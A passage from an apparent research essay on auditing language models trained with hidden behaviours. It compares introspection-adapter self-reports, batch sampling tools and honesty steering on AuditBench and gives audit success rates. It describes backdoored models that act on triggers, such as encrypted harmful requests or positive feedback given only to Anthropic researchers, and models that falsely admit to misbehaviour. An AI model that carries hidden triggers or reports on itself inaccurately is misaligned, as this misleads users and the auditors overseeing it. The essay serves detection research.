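
An adapter's reports also depend on the mix of models in its training set. When Shenoy and colleagues also trained the adapter on models that play harmless experts, the share of correct reports from AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6% on average. They suspect that these additions biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour. If an auditor is looking for a behaviour unlike any in the training set, the adapter's failure to report it is therefore weaker evidence that the behaviour is absent.

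### Testing a self-report with queries

An auditor can treat each self-report as a hypothesis and test it with queries. If a model reports that it gives dangerous cooking advice, the auditor can ask it for many recipes and compare them with another model's.

A short calculation, which comes from none of these papers, shows how many false reports an auditor can afford. Let *q* be the share of all inputs that contain the trigger, and *q*′ its share among the inputs that a true report suggests trying. A 95% chance of meeting the trigger takes about 3/*q* random queries, or 3/*q*′ queries guided by the report. With *k* hypotheses to test, the guided search needs fewer queries if

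*k* < *q*′/*q*.

Suppose a trigger appears in 0.1% of all inputs but in 5% of requests for recipes. Testing one hypothesis takes about 60 queries, so the auditor could test ten, nine of them false, with 600 queries, while random sampling would take about 3,000. The saving would disappear at about 50 hypotheses. The 500 answers that SAR collects would also reduce it, though the auditor could collect fewer.

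A report makes a behaviour easier to elicit only if it points to the right kind of input. If a model answers in French only when it sees a made-up marker, a true report that it sometimes answers in French leaves *q*′ no larger than *q*. Sixty queries without the marker would all get English replies, and the auditor would discard a correct hypothesis. A failed test therefore counts against a report only if the test inputs were likely to contain the trigger. Even a report that doesn't help find the trigger could help the auditor recognise a subtle behaviour more often when it does appear.

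The best available evidence on the combined procedure comes from giving Haiku different tools in addition to chat.

| Tool added to chat | Successful audits (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Self-reports from an introspection adapter | 59 |
| Batches of raw text for the target model to continue | 58.0 |
| Batches of conversations in which the target model writes the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Batches of replies whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6 |
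| Summaries of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9 |
| Replies after a change to the target model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3 |

(The second row comes from Shenoy and colleagues, the others from Sheshadri and colleagues.)

Self-reports raised success by more than 23 points over chat alone. This is good evidence that a self-report followed by queries can beat queries alone, at least for an auditor that writes its prompts one at a time. It is doubtful that self-reports beat sampling on a larger scale. Batch tools write up to 100 varied prompts at once and return all the responses, and the best of them came within about a point of the self-reports. Shenoy and colleagues claim a larger lead because they give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues' own paper gives 58.0%.

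Not all of these tools sample behaviour in the usual sense. A model trained on documents about its behaviour may reproduce their content when it continues raw text, and on such models the raw-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations. The budgets also differ, because the experiment limited how much Haiku could write but not how many responses it could draw from the target. Building an introspection adapter requires hundreds of specially trained models, but the adapter can then be used in many audits of models built from the same base.

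How the combination compares with self-reports alone is unknown. Shenoy and colleagues came closest to testing this, using nine models that comply with harmful requests only when they are encrypted. A program condensed the self-reports into five guesses without sending any further queries, and at least one guess was right 57.8% of the time. The guesses described compliance with harmful requests but never the encryption. This result cannot be compared with the 59% in the table, which came from different models and allowed ten guesses.

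Some of the AuditBench models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treat everyone else normally. Haiku rarely discovered this by chatting. When it had the target model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. Haiku then compared the feedback given to users from different companies, and identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The invented messages revealed the trigger, which self-reports often get wrong, although they were not self-reports themselves.

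The change meant to make target models more honest lowered the audits' success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. It often led the models to admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and Haiku pursued these admissions instead of asking more productive questions. Combining queries with unreliable self-reports can therefore work less well than using queries alone. The summaries of test conversations had mixed effects. With them, Haiku found models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17, but found models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37, down from 60. It also queried the target about a third as often after reading the summaries.

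The calculation above assumes an auditor that drops a hypothesis after 60 failed tests and moves on to the next. Haiku evidently did not work like that, and a more capable or better-instructed auditor might lose less to false reports. To find out whether combining self-reports and queries works better than using either alone, an experimenter would have to audit the same models all three ways, allowing the same number of target responses each time. Shenoy and colleagues have released their adapters, and Sheshadri and colleagues their models and auditing agent, so this experiment would not require training new models.
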